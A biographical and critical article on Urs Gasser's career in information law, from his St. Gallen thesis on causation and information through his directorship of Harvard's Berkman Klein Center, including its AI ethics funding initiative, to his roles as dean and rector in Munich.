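# Urs Gasser's career: information law in St. Gallen, the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, and the Technical University of Munich

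## Legal training and information law in St. Gallen, 1997–2009

Urs Gasser is a Swiss legal scholar who works on the law of information and digital technology. He trained at the University of St. Gallen, in eastern Switzerland, and at Harvard Law School. From 2009 to 2021 he ran Harvard's research center on the internet and society, the Berkman Klein Center, which was called the Berkman Center in his first years there. Since then he has been a professor, dean and rector in Munich.

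| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | First law degree (lic. iur.) | University of St. Gallen |
| 2001 | Doctorate in law (Dr. iur.) | University of St. Gallen |
| Early 2000s | Executive manager, Research Center for Information Law | University of St. Gallen |
| 2003 | LL.M. | Harvard Law School |
| 2003–2005 | Research fellow | Berkman Center, Harvard |
| From 2005 | Faculty fellow | Berkman Center, Harvard |
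| 2006–2009 | Associate professor of law; director, Research Center for Information Law | University of St. Gallen |
| January 2009–2021 | Executive director | Berkman (later Berkman Klein) Center, Harvard |
| From July 2013 | Professor of Practice | Harvard Law School |
| Since 2021 | Professor of Public Policy, Governance and Innovative Technology; dean of the School of Social Sciences and Technology; rector of the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy | Technical University of Munich |

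When Harvard Law School announced his 2009 appointment, it gave the years of his degrees and translated the two Swiss ones as "J.D." and "S.J.D." An LL.M. is a one-year master's degree that lawyers often take abroad after a first law degree. Harvard also awarded him its Landon H. Gammon Fellowship for academic excellence. The Berkman Center's 2008–09 annual report dates his start as executive director to January 2009. *Urs Gasser Appointed as Professor of Practice at Harvard Law School* dates his professorship from July 2013, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Urs Gasser* lists his Munich titles.

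### A thesis on what information causes

Gasser's field is information law, the study of how law deals with information and communication in any setting, from contracts and liability to privacy and copyright. He learned it in St. Gallen from Jean Nicolas Druey and Herbert Burkert. In the mid-1990s, Druey had published a book centered on the difficulty that courts depend on things an outsider can check, while information has its effect in a person's mind. *Urs Gasser*, a biography on legalanthology.ch, an online anthology of Swiss legal writing, describes Gasser's early work as heavily influenced by Druey's.

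Gasser's doctoral thesis examined information in the law of liability. C.H. Beck, a Munich legal publisher, published it in 2002 as *Kausalität und Zurechnung von Information als Rechtsproblem*, roughly "causation and attribution of information as a legal problem". To hold someone liable, a court normally needs a cause and an effect. According to the Berkman Center's prize notice, *Berkman Fellow Urs Gasser Earns Prestigious Professor Walther Hug-Preis Schweiz Award*, Gasser asked whether the peculiarities of information call for a "paradigm shift" in the cause-and-effect assumptions behind law-making and legal reasoning.

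In his 2002 essay *What is Information Law*, Gasser sketched an answer to the title question with a medical case. A patient sues after a risky operation fails, because the doctor never warned him. The doctor replies that the patient would have consented anyway, so the court has to decide what the patient would have done if warned. Gasser argued that the effect of information depends on the person and the context, and that nobody can strictly prove it, even when the information was passed on and the question is not hypothetical.

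When causes are uncertain, procedural law lets judges weigh evidence freely, accept a lower standard of proof, presume causation or reverse the burden of proof. Gasser concluded that these measures help only in part and under specific conditions. He proposed treating causation by information as a normative matter. The court would weigh the influences on the person, using common sense and what specialists know about how people generally behave, and reach a decision on liability by argument. In complex cases, where he thought even this fails, the court should look mainly at the norm that governed the information and give less attention to the information's actual effect. This amounts to a qualified yes to the thesis's question, because causation remains a requirement for liability but becomes a judgment that the court must justify.

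The thesis won three prizes. In 2002 the University of St. Gallen gave it the Walther Hug-Preis St. Gallen and the Rudolf Maeder-Preis, both for the year's best doctorate in law and public affairs, and the Professor Walther Hug Foundation then awarded it its national prize. Harvard's notices describe the national prize as an award for the best dissertation in the country. The anthology's biography has "one of the best", which fits the evidence better because the University of Basel's *Winners of the Professor Walther Hug Prize* lists two winners from Basel alone in each of 2021, 2022 and 2023.

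### From computer law to information law

Gasser's 2002 essay grew out of a September 2001 forum on European information law in Nuremberg, according to legalanthology.ch's *What is Information Law*, which calls the essay a "highly convincing" inaugural piece. It opens with the case of a woman in Dubai whose husband had sent her a text message that read, "Why are you so late? I disown you." Under the rule as Gasser gives it, a Muslim man can divorce his wife by speaking the formula of disowning three times. The woman asked the court whether a text message could have the same effect.

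The court held that a text message could effect a divorce on four conditions. First, the husband had to be the sender, which raises the problem of authenticating a message and attributing it to a person. Second, the words had to be unambiguous, which Gasser treats as a question of information quality. Third, the husband had to intend a divorce, which raises the question of how far to protect the recipient's expectation if he was joking. Fourth, the message had to appear on the wife's screen. Gasser did not label this last condition, but it raises the old contract-law question of whether a declaration takes effect when it is sent or when it arrives. The court also listed other wordings it would accept, because a text message has room for so few characters. The family court was deciding questions of information law, and most of its decision would apply equally to a letter.

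Gasser's essay traced the term "information law" to Herbert Fiedler, who used it around 1970 for the rules that electronic data processing had made necessary. In the mid-1970s, Wilhelm Steinmüller was likewise concerned with automated processing and with who controls information in society. At that stage, information law was more or less computer law. Later definitions focused on information instead of computers. Hans-Peter Bull defined the subject in 1987 as the law of informational relations. Ulrich Sieber separated it from the law of information technology and assigned it four questions: who may dispose of information, who is entitled to it, how the law protects secrets, and who is liable for data. Egbert Dommering based his definition on the process of communication, from producing information to consulting it. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, later Gasser's co-author, based his on the relations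 between people and information. Gasser also described an opposite movement, mainly among Americans, that treated technology as the regulator under the slogan "Code is law".

By 2001 information law covered many topics, and Gasser took from Burkert a list of seven ongoing debates: infrastructure, illegal content, ownership, identity, data protection, electronic democracy and ethics. He also saw topics returning to the older branches of law they had come from. European rules for online commerce, for example, relied on duties to inform and rights to withdraw that were only partly new. If mostly old rules apply to new technology, a field defined by technology has little content of its own, so Gasser proposed defining information law by its perspective instead.

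Gasser's approach, which he called the St. Gallen research approach, has no fixed definition of information. The word may refer to bits and bytes in one dispute and to what a message meant to its reader in another, and the law should use the sense that fits the facts. Gasser thought the law could not ignore meaning when regulating relations between people. He gave the approach five features.

1. It cuts across the branches of law. Administrative, criminal and civil law all have norms on information, as do the rules of procedure, and one problem usually draws on several of them.
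2. It is interdisciplinary, because questions about the information society arise where law, technology, business and politics meet.
3. It is partly phenomenological, meaning that it starts from how information actually behaves. For that it borrows from linguistics, communication science, the philosophy of language and even physics, though only to answer legal questions.
4. It stays inside the legal system. Contract, tort, good faith and ownership still apply, but new facts put them under strain. Neither law nor information has priority, since law is itself information.
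5. It works in fields of tension: international rules against local context, binding statements against non-binding ones, hierarchy against decentralisation.

Some of these descriptions would also fit environmental law. The phenomenological part is the distinctive one, and all three of the essay's illustrations depend on it.

The thesis is again about causation, now with consequences for practice. If a bank gives a misleading reference and a merchant then delivers goods on credit, the link between the two can only be more or less probable. In a dispute over whether a couple would have used contraception had they known that a sterilisation can fail, a specialist's statistics do not settle the matter, because the court has to consider that particular couple. If an official health warning ruins a food producer's sales, liability depends less on how shoppers reacted than on whether the authority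 explained the risk, weighed its information and worded the warning for its audience.

Gasser then illustrated information overload with figures from the German stock market. Listed companies there had to publish price-sensitive news at once to give investors a clearer view. The number of these announcements by domestic issuers rose from 992 in 1995 to 3,219 in 1999. The federal securities regulator welcomed the rise in principle, but complained that many announcements did not meet the legal test and that some companies were using them for public relations. Readers found it harder to pick out what mattered. Gasser argued that the supply of information grows while the human capacity to process it stays the same, and that people who cannot tell which items are relevant feel uninformed. A duty to disclose therefore only makes transparency possible. Whether investors see more clearly depends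 on them, on the market and on how the media present the news.

His last illustration concerns the limits of law-making. People who exchange information form expectations, and some of these survive disappointment. A patient whose doctor once lied, for example, still expects doctors to tell the truth. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Gasser treated such expectations as norms, which courts sometimes turn into law. In one case, a Swiss bank recommended a customer to a foreign bank but avoided the question of creditworthiness, saying it had never had occasion to look into it closely. A foreign firm relied on this, sold the customer textiles and accepted bills of exchange that were never paid. The Swiss federal court ruled that people with special knowledge need not answer such a question, but if they do, they must answer truthfully whenever they can see that the answer may have serious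 consequences.

Liability here rests on the general duty of good faith, which could apply too broadly. Every conversation creates expectations, and a law that enforced them all would leave people little freedom to talk. German and Swiss courts therefore require a special relationship between the parties, which most theories explain by trust. But trust itself grows out of the exchange, so the same thing serves as both the basis of liability and its limit. Gasser said that a third criterion was needed and left it to later research. He was better at showing why existing rules fail than at proposing new ones, which is perhaps reasonable for an introduction.

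The approach received good attention in Central Europe, but there was little interest in theory of this kind in English-speaking countries, according to the introduction to the information law section at legalanthology.ch. The introduction calls Druey the father of the approach and reports that the St. Gallen work partly lost momentum after Druey and Rainer J. Schweizer retired and Gasser left for Harvard.

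### Harvard and back, 2002–2009

Gasser arrived at Harvard as an LL.M. student in 2002. In an interview for the Berkman Center's *Featured Fellow* series, he recalled working as a teaching assistant to John Palfrey, then the center's executive director, on an online course about digital entrepreneurship. He had planned to go home after graduating, but the center invited him to stay for a year as a fellow.

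Accounts differ on how long he stayed. Harvard Law School dates the fellowship from 2002 to 2004, while legalanthology.ch's biography *Urs Gasser* dates it from 2002 to 2005. He was most likely a fellow for two years, from 2003 to 2005. The Berkman Center welcomed him as a fellow for the 2003–2004 school year, when he already had his LL.M. In February 2009, the center wrote that he had spent two years as a research fellow after his time as a student. Gasser himself says he returned in 2005.

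His main work was the Digital Media Project, a study of the move from analogue to digital media under the law professor Terry Fisher and Palfrey. Gasser examined whether the laws of Western Europe and the developed Asia-Pacific countries would help or hinder global media services. He co-wrote a 2004 case study of Apple's iTunes store and researched how European countries were putting the EU's copyright directive into national law. The Berkman Center, his employer, later called him "once our most productive Research Fellow". Its publication list shows eight items under his name between November 2003 and July 2005, two of them versions of the iTunes study.

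In the interview he argued that online music shops had shifted copyright in favor of its owners. The shops sold songs with digital rights management, software that restricts what a buyer can do with a file. New laws forbade people to bypass this software, and the shops' terms of service restricted buyers further. Together, these measures could take away the freedom to make a private copy, which many copyright acts allow. Yet Gasser said that law's struggle with new technology was not a fault, because it lets a society renegotiate old bargains, provided that consumers have as much bargaining power as the industry.

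He also started the Harvard-Yale Cyberscholar Working Group and taught a course on the internet and society with Palfrey at Harvard's extension school. Back in St. Gallen, he held a professorship from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the first in the law faculty, and headed the Research Center for Information Law.

Sources also disagree about who founded that center. *Breaking Down Digital Barriers*, a Berkman Center press release for a study that Gasser himself led with Palfrey, says that Druey, Burkert and Schweizer established it in 2000. The cantonal archive, Staatsarchiv St. Gallen, gives the same year in its record *Forschungsstelle für Informationsrecht*, and lists Druey and Schweizer as the first directors and Gasser as a director from 2006 to 2009. These sources are better evidence than Harvard's 2009 notices, which say that Gasser "launched" the center after his return, or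 the anthology, which names him as a co-founder with Druey and Burkert. Gasser was there early, though. The Berkman notice that welcomed him as a fellow calls him the center's executive manager.

As director, Gasser continued to do basic research and teach. In blog posts such as *The Future of Books in the Digital Age*, he described a master's seminar on the economics of intellectual property, with Palfrey as a guest lecturer. The posts also covered a free online collection of the Swiss data protection commission's decisions from 1993 to 2006, many of them previously unpublished. Palfrey joined the center's executive committee in 2006.

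### Interoperability

The two centers' largest joint project dealt with interoperability, the ability of different systems, devices or programs to exchange and use information. Palfrey and Gasser released the results in Washington on 14 November 2007. Their teams had studied three cases: music with digital locks, systems that establish a user's identity online, and "mashups" (web services that combine data or functions from several sources).

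The core finding of *Study Released* (Gasser, 2007) is that more interoperability generally fosters innovation. In the three cases, it also improved consumer choice, ease of use, access to content and diversity. But it is not always good for everyone. Someone who wants completely secure software, for example, should probably accept limited interoperability. Companies can achieve interoperability by licensing each other's technology, designing products to work together or agreeing on a standard, and governments can also intervene. To choose among these options, Palfrey and Gasser proposed first identifying the real goal, since interoperability is only a means. The next steps are to consider how mature the technology and market are and what habits users have, and then to compare the options for effectiveness, efficiency and flexibility.

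On the contested question of the state's role, Palfrey and Gasser held that private firms should generally lead. Government could bring the parties together, mandate a standard that industry already broadly agreed on, or act afterwards against firms that abused their position. They also saw a weakness in private solutions, because a firm such as Facebook opens its platform to outside programs under a contract that it can change at any time.

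Microsoft sponsored the research and had an interest in whether governments dictate technical standards. The press release put private leadership first, while Gasser's own post listed it last among the findings. The conclusion may still be right, but three case studies are weak evidence for a general rule about markets, and Gasser wrote that much research remained, "including empirical studies!"

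The project grew into a book by Palfrey and Gasser, *Interop: The Promise and Perils of Highly Interconnected Systems* (Basic Books, 2012). The biography in the anthology reports favourable reviews in *Science* and *Nature*. In *What is “Optimal Interoperability”?* (2012), a reviewer for the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, who admits to being hard on such books, called the pair's work a welcome change from the usual ones.

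### Born Digital

Palfrey and Gasser had meanwhile reached a much wider public with *Born Digital* (2008), a book for parents and teachers about "digital natives", people born after 1980 who grew up with digital media. Palfrey (2008) wrote in *First Few Reactions to Born Digital* that the book took about four years to plan, research and write. It discusses information overload and the quality of information, two of the problems in Gasser's 2002 essay, as problems that children face.

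Palfrey and Gasser's book on digital natives also reflects Gasser's doubts about the reach of law. Harvard Law School's *Protecting and learning from digital natives* summarizes the book's advice as recognizing that many online dangers are old ones in a new form, and that education is often a better first response than a ban. On privacy, Palfrey and Gasser pointed to Facebook's 2006 news feed. Some 750,000 users joined a group against it within days, and the company changed the feature and gave users more control. They wrote that "the limits of law are sharply apparent" in many of these problems, and they wanted law to enable the good things young people were already doing. In their model, responsibility starts with young users themselves and extends to family, teachers and companies, and finally to legislators.

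Reviewers' opinions of the book depended roughly on what they wanted from it. Thierer (2008), in *Understanding Our Digital Kids*, ranked it a close runner-up for technology book of the year, and *Library Journal* put it among the best science and technology books of 2008. Academic readers were less enthusiastic. Song (2009), in *It's A (Digital) Jungle Out There*, credited Palfrey and Gasser with synthesising an enormous amount of research, but called their composite portrait of the digital native "a pastiche at best", because it showed someone creative and active on one page and distracted and gullible on another.

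In *John Palfrey and Urs Gasser, Born Digital*, Sozio (2010) criticized the term "digital natives". She argued that a blanket label for a generation hides the inequalities within it, and that the book at times assumes young people with internet access also know how to use it well. She also found the method vague and the solutions centered on the West. Sozio granted that Palfrey and Gasser had acknowledged the gaps in access and skill, but they devoted most of the book to what digital natives have in common. When they revised it in 2016, they changed the subtitle from *Understanding the First Generation of Digital Natives* to *How Children Grow Up in a Digital Age*.

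## Directing the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, 2009–2021

Harvard's center on the internet and society opened in 1997 with a gift from Jack N. and Lillian R. Berkman and was named for them. It became the Berkman Klein Center in July 2016 because Michael R. Klein, who earned his LL.M. at Harvard in 1967, gave it $15 million, a sum the center announced in *Michael R. Klein Supports Future of Cyberspace Exploration and Study*. According to the center's *Funding & Support Policies*, Klein's gift pays for core costs and allows new projects. Most of the center's other outside support has come from foundation grants, typically for particular research.

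Professors are in charge of the center. Its board of directors, most of whom are from the law school, takes part in key decisions and searches for a new executive director when the post is vacant. Terry Fisher chaired the board for 12 years until 2014, and by 2018 the faculty chair was Jonathan Zittrain, one of the center's founders. As executive director, Gasser led the staff. He also sat on the board, so he helped set the center's direction as well as carry it out.

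Other people produced much of the Berkman Klein Center's work in Gasser's years. The center's *Year in Review 2018–2019* lists a contact person for each project, which is a fair guide to who was responsible. Gasser was the contact for the AI initiative and the international network. Fisher taught the copyright course, which had 350 students from 55 countries. Christopher Bavitz was the contact for the law clinic, which had 66 student places that year. Yochai Benkler and MIT's Ethan Zuckerman led Media Cloud, an archive of online news for researchers.

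### Executive director and Professor of Practice

The post was open because Gasser's predecessor and co-author, John Palfrey, had become the law school's vice dean for library and information resources in 2008. Palfrey stayed at the center as a faculty co-director. In Harvard Law School's announcement, he praised Gasser's mix of "familiar and fresh perspectives". Palfrey later left to head Phillips Academy, a boarding school in Massachusetts, an appointment the center announced in November 2011.

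In July 2013 Gasser also became Professor of Practice at the law school. Harvard gives these professorships to people whose teaching draws on work in legal practice, the courts, policy or governance. His appointment was for a renewable five-year term and added teaching to what was otherwise a management job. Fisher and Martha Minow, then the dean, wrote in the Berkman Center's announcement that the appointment would "enhance and extend, not detract from" his work at the center. He was also still teaching in St. Gallen and at the management school of Fudan University in China. The first term ended in mid-2018, and a conference biography from that autumn still lists the title, so Harvard must have renewed it.

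### The Network of Centers

In her 2013 statement, Minow singled out the Network of Centers, which was then a few months old. The center and seven co-organizers from abroad had launched it at a symposium at Harvard Law School on 6–8 December 2012, held to find ways for internet research centers to work together. The MacArthur Foundation gave $75,000 for the meeting, and a further grant helped expand the network.

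Some of the early work depended on partners in many countries. In early 2015 the network's researchers published national case studies on the liability of online intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's content. They also compared groups in which governments, companies and civil society make decisions together, and in August 2015 turned the results into a guide for people who lead such groups. In 2017 the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro and the Berkman Klein Center held a three-day symposium on AI and inclusion on the network's behalf. More than 170 people from over 40 countries took part (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022, *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report*).

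The network had more than 100 member institutions by 2019. That number does not show how much the members did together, and the Berkman Klein Center's account of that year mostly describes conferences, in Istanbul, Jakarta and Tunis. A more solid result is the Digital Asia Hub, a think tank in Hong Kong that the center incubated and was still active in 2022. Its executive director, Malavika Jayaram, told Etulain and colleagues that at the start her team saw nobody else studying trends across the region.

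### Young people, schools and the cloud

Youth and Media, a project on how 12- to 18-year-olds use digital technology, continued the research behind *Born Digital*. Sandra Cortesi directed it, and Gasser was a frequent co-author. The project aimed to give policymakers evidence on a subject where they had little.

The best evidence came from a survey with the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Between July and September 2012, Pew interviewed 802 parents and their 802 children aged 12 to 17 by telephone, and the Berkman team added focus groups with teenagers. The two centers published the results in several reports up to August 2013, which the Berkman Klein Center summarizes on Gasser's page:

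- 37% of the teenagers had a smartphone, up from 23% in 2011, and about one in four went online mostly by phone.
- 58% had downloaded an app, and more than half of those who used apps had avoided one because of worries about personal information.
- 81% of parents whose children were online worried about how much advertisers could learn about them, and 46% were "very" concerned.

Teenagers were sharing more about themselves than in earlier years, but they were also taking steps to protect that information, and many worked out their privacy settings alone. People may exaggerate their caution to an interviewer, but the findings come from a national sample, a much firmer basis than *Born Digital* had, and they count against the idea that young people do not care about privacy.

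By 2019, the team had also made more than 100 teaching materials, all free to use. In his introduction to the annual report, Gasser wrote that materials in over 40 languages had reached more than 350,000 young people and educators, though the project's chapter in the same report gives the number of languages as "over 35". Facebook adopted some of the center's materials and translated them into more than 30 languages. These figures measure distribution, not whether the children learned anything from the lessons.

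Schools were meanwhile moving pupils' records and homework to the cloud, meaning computers run by outside companies and reached over the internet. Gasser led the center's research on cloud computing. In March 2014 he published a paper on how the law and cloud innovation affect each other, and another with David O'Brien on what governments can do about the technology. The center's Student Privacy Initiative applied the same questions to schools. It held a workshop in April 2013, published a report in November, and then met with the Consortium for School Networking, an association for school technology. That meeting led to recommendations for school districts and a brief on what young people thought of restrictions and monitoring. Further papers followed in 2014 and 2015. The center often worked this way under Gasser, bringing people together, mapping the problem and writing advice, though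 it is much less clear what the districts did with the advice.

### Digital tools against COVID-19

The pandemic required faster work than a two-year series of workshops allowed. On 24 March 2020 the center published a letter in which Gasser and a group of health researchers argued that aggregated mobility data, which show how groups of people move, could help fight the virus if safeguards were in place. By April he was working with Harvard's medical and public health schools on using such data.

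In July he and colleagues from the Health Ethics and Policy Lab at ETH Zurich published a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* that classified the digital tools against COVID-19, set out the ethical problems and offered decision-makers a guide for working through them. That same month Harvard law students wrote briefings on the contact-tracing apps of Switzerland, Germany and Singapore and on Taiwan's digital quarantine system. In May 2021 Palfrey and Gasser returned to the theme of *Interop*, arguing that testing and tracing systems have to work across borders because infections cross them too.

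### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

The largest project of Gasser's time began on 10 January 2017, when a group of donors announced a $27 million fund for research on AI in the public interest. The Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) named the two institutions as the fund's academic base. Joichi Ito directed the Media Lab, a design and technology laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The donors were the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar; the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman; the Knight and Hewlett foundations; and the investor Jim Pallotta.

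The donors' fiscal agent hired Etulain and colleagues as consultants to evaluate the work. They count $26 million: $10 million each from Hoffman and Luminate (an Omidyar organization), $5 million from Knight and $1 million from Hewlett. They do not list Pallotta, which probably explains the missing $1 million.

The Initiative was both a research program and a fund that made grants to others, and it distributed about $23.3 million. From October 2017 a steering committee of 18, six of them voting members, advised on which projects to choose. A director, Tim Hwang, was hired to coordinate the selection with the two centers and oversee the grants. Decisions were meant to be quick and informal, reflecting what the evaluators call a "Silicon Valley mindset".

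| Recipient | Awards | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Berkman Klein Center, 2017–2019 | 3 | $8,314,773 |
| MIT Media Lab, 2017–2018 | 2 | $6,167,663 |
| Organizations known to the director or the two centers | 29 | $8,093,448 |
| Winners of an open competition on AI and the news, 2019 | 7 | $750,000 |

The two centers that had proposed the program thus received 62% of the money, and most of the rest went to organizations that they or the director already knew. Only the last $750,000 was open to any applicant. Etulain and colleagues recommend that future donors consider capping grants to any one type of organization, and they note that only 6 of the 39 grantees were outside the United States. Yet at the start, Gasser had said in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million* that he was excited about bringing in voices "from other parts of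 the world".

The first grants funded work on the quality of news and information, criminal justice and self-driving cars. Gasser's speaker biography for a 2018 privacy conference describes him as co-leader of the Initiative with a particular interest in global governance and inclusion. Work in this area included advising international bodies and helping to start a research center on AI and data governance at Singapore Management University. Other parts of the center trained officials from the offices of 36 state attorneys general, ran a program in which people from industry and government built projects together, and supported *Network Propaganda*, a book by Benkler and two colleagues on disinformation in American politics.

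How much this changed is hard to establish. The evaluators read over 200 documents and interviewed 30 people, 25 of them grantees, but only 8 of the 37 grantees who received their survey answered it. The evidence for most of the successes therefore comes from people who had spent the grant money. The following three are among those the center counts as its own.

In November 2017 and February 2018, Harvard and MIT researchers wrote to the Massachusetts legislature about risk assessment tools, software that scores defendants to help courts decide whom to detain before trial. They asked for a more thorough study of the tools' pros and cons, and both centers reported that legislators changed the bill accordingly. This is the most direct of the three examples because the letters made a specific request.

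The second concerns the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Forty-two countries adopted the principles. Gasser wrote in the annual report that his team "provided expert guidance" to the group that developed them. The evaluation makes a stronger claim, that this guidance "resulted in" the principles. Gasser's wording is safer, because the OECD's group also took advice from others.

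The third is a 2018 US Senate bill that would have given internet companies a duty of care toward their users' data, much like a doctor's toward a patient. It drew on Zittrain's idea of "information fiduciaries", but he and the Yale law professor Jack Balkin had published that idea in *The Atlantic* in October 2016, three months before the fund existed.

The evaluators counted more than 250 publications across all grantees. In a random sample of 45 academic publications, a third had at least 100 citations and almost a third had five or fewer. About a quarter of the grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or industry practice. The two centers had also promised a "common roof" for researchers on AI ethics, but the evaluators found no sustained collaboration between the Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab, and no official effort to bring the funded projects together. This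 weakness is surprising because the Berkman Klein Center's executive director was known for building networks. The center's own grants covered the years to 2019, and the last project in the Initiative finished in 2022.

### Industry money and AI ethics

By then the Initiative had a severe critic in Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's group on AI ethics. Ochigame left in August 2019, after Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and that December published *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) in The Intercept.

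Ochigame's argument starts from three ways a government can treat a risky technology. It can leave the technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict or even ban it. Technology companies accept the first two and fight the third. For example, several cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that required tests for bias. Ochigame argued that research on how to make algorithms "fair" helps the companies because it presents the problem as one of adjustment and makes the second option academically respectable, and called the field the product of "a strategic lobbying effort" that had enlisted universities.

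The main evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In late 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California bill that would expand the use of risk assessment tools before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed these tools altogether and objected that the draft treated them as fixable with better data. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito agreed privately that the group would "water down" criticism, but the Media Lab remained a member.

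Ochigame's target was Ito, and the essay does not mention Gasser. Parts of the charge still reach the Berkman Klein Center. It too was a partner, according to the Partnership on AI's *Berkman Klein Center at Harvard University*. Three quarters of the Initiative's money came from Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, and from Omidyar's organization, and its first director had led public policy on AI at Google. The Berkman Klein Center's *Past Support* includes Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM. (Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as the essay discloses.)

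The center does not appear to have answered the essay in public, but its position was already on record. In the 2018–19 annual report, Zittrain described the center as familiar with the private sector "but not beholden or subordinate to its companies". Its funding rules treat company money as gifts, with no promised results, and the center puts such gifts at no more than 10% of its yearly budget. By December 2024 it had no corporate funding. But the 10% figure leaves out rich individuals such as Hoffman, who were the main donors here. Benkler, one of the center's directors, had gone further than Zittrain in *Nature* in May 2019. He wrote that companies could not keep the power they had gained to frame research on their own systems, which is close to Ochigame's complaint.

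The Initiative's grants are a better defense than any of these statements. It gave $500,000 to the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, whose campaign contributed to eight local bans on face surveillance. Ochigame said the talk of ethics was meant to prevent this kind of law. The Initiative also gave $235,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that helped defendants challenge secret software in court. But advocacy groups together received about 5% of the money, so these grants disprove only the strongest version of the charge.

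Gasser co-led a program that technology investors largely funded. He also had industry ties. Harvard Law School described him in 2009 as an adviser to international technology companies, and Microsoft had sponsored his early study of interoperability. None of this shows that a donor changed any of his conclusions. Ochigame's argument does not depend on that, since money can also shape a field by influencing which questions researchers study. The evidence about Gasser is too thin to show whether this happened in his case.

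### Leaving Harvard

In April 2021 the center announced that Gasser would step down that summer for a new professorship in Munich. In *A Thank You Letter to the Berkman Klein Center Community*, he wrote that after twelve years in the post and almost twenty abroad, he wanted to return to Europe and be closer to his family.

The Berkman Klein Center's announcement, *Urs Gasser to embark on new role across the Atlantic*, consists largely of tributes. Zittrain credited him with creating a space where the center's members got to know one another and improved their work. Benkler praised his research on young people, interoperability and information quality, and his skill at building research teams. Ruth Okediji, another director, said he had extended the center's work to the problems of the Global South. Sebastian Diaz, the director of technology, pointed to the Network of Centers and added that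 the travel alone was "daunting".

All of these people had worked with him or for him and were writing for a farewell, so their remarks are much better evidence that he was well liked than of what he achieved. The claim about his international reach is the best supported, because the network and the Digital Asia Hub exist.

The board had not yet begun its search when the center announced his departure. Sue Hendrickson, a lawyer from private practice, later became executive director. Gasser kept his affiliation, and the Berkman Klein Center now lists him as a "Director". This most likely means he sits on the board, since the center uses the same title for Benkler. He has continued to publish with the center, including materials on child safety online in June 2025.

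## Dean and rector in Munich since 2021

In the fall of 2021, Gasser moved to the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He took up a chair in public policy, governance and innovative technology there and became founding dean of the TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology. On 1 October, he also became rector of the Hochschule für Politik München (HfP, the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy), a political science institution that belongs to TUM in some respects and is independent in others.

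The professorship is closest to his earlier work. His TUM profile, *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser*, describes research on how society and new technology affect each other, especially what AI, quantum technology and virtual or augmented reality mean for social life and regulation. The chair's TUM website lists seven other staff members. Their projects include work on AI governance and educational technology, and a doctoral network called alignAI. Another project, on children's online safety, continues a theme from Harvard.

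A professor directs a small team, but as dean and rector Gasser gained a say over budgets, appointments and teaching. The members of the school elected him dean, and a board that includes delegates of the Bavarian parliament elected him rector.

### HfP and the Bavarian parliament

Parliament founded HfP in 1950. The idea came from the American occupying power, according to the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy, and American political science was the model. For decades HfP was close to Munich's other large university, the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität, without being a full institution of higher education under Bavarian law. In 2011 a debate grew over the quality of its teaching and its place in the state's education system, which led to a reform, according to a paper of the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament. HfP had no professorships of its own until it moved to TUM on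 1 December 2014.

Gasser's predecessor, Eugénia da Conceição-Heldt, carried out the reform. She was rector of HfP and founding dean of the TUM School of Governance, the faculty TUM set up to support it. TUM's president, Thomas Hofmann, credited her with 14 new professorships. Under her, HfP turned to the relationship between politics and technology.

The *Zeitschrift für Politik*, a political science journal, had appeared in association with HfP for almost six decades. In an undated *Editorial*, the journal ended the association because HfP's new, narrower focus no longer matched the journal's view of political science, which covers the whole subject.

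The much-amended *Gesetz über die Hochschule für Politik München* (1970) governs HfP, a public corporation. For its bachelor's and master's programs, HfP counts as part of TUM, which awards the degrees. In other matters it acts on its own, under the supervision of the science ministry. Its core professors hold TUM professorships but do most of their teaching at HfP.

Parliament keeps its influence through a 20-member advisory board. Each parliamentary group names one member, or two if it has more than 50 deputies. Ten seats go to elected members of HfP's senate and one to TUM's president, and people from research, culture, business and professional life fill the rest. The board elects the rector by secret ballot, but only TUM's president can propose candidates. The science minister then appoints the rector. Gasser therefore needed the support of both the university and the board.

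As rector, he runs HfP's daily business, supervises the academic staff it employs and decides who receives teaching assignments. He can act alone on urgent matters, and he must stop any decision that breaks the law. He also normally chairs the committees that select new professors, which is probably the power with the most lasting effect, since a professor may stay for decades.

Gasser does not control the budget of the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy (HfP). The board sets the budget and the number of posts, and an administrative director manages the budget without taking instructions from him. The board can open or close a degree program only with the agreement of TUM's president, who is also the professors' superior. The school's notice of Gasser's reappointment lists "making financial decisions" and "approving resolutions and amendments" among his duties, which makes the office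 sound more powerful than it is under the HfP law.

Gasser's job includes representing HfP in public. According to the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy's *Ceremony at the Bavarian State Parliament*, he argued at the ceremony in parliament for HfP's 75th anniversary that a resilient democracy depends less on defending proven structures than on designing the new order with the future in mind.

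### Three units become one school

Gasser is dean of the School of Social Sciences and Technology, which came out of a reorganization of the whole university. TUM began to merge its faculties into larger "schools" in 2020 and now has seven. Gasser's school began work on 1 October 2021 and held its founding ceremony two weeks later, with John Palfrey as one of the two guest speakers.

Three units went into it:

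- the TUM School of Education, founded in 2009, which trained teachers and studied learning;
- the Munich Center for Technology in Society, founded in 2012, which studied the social side of science and engineering;
- the TUM School of Governance, founded in 2017, which taught political science.

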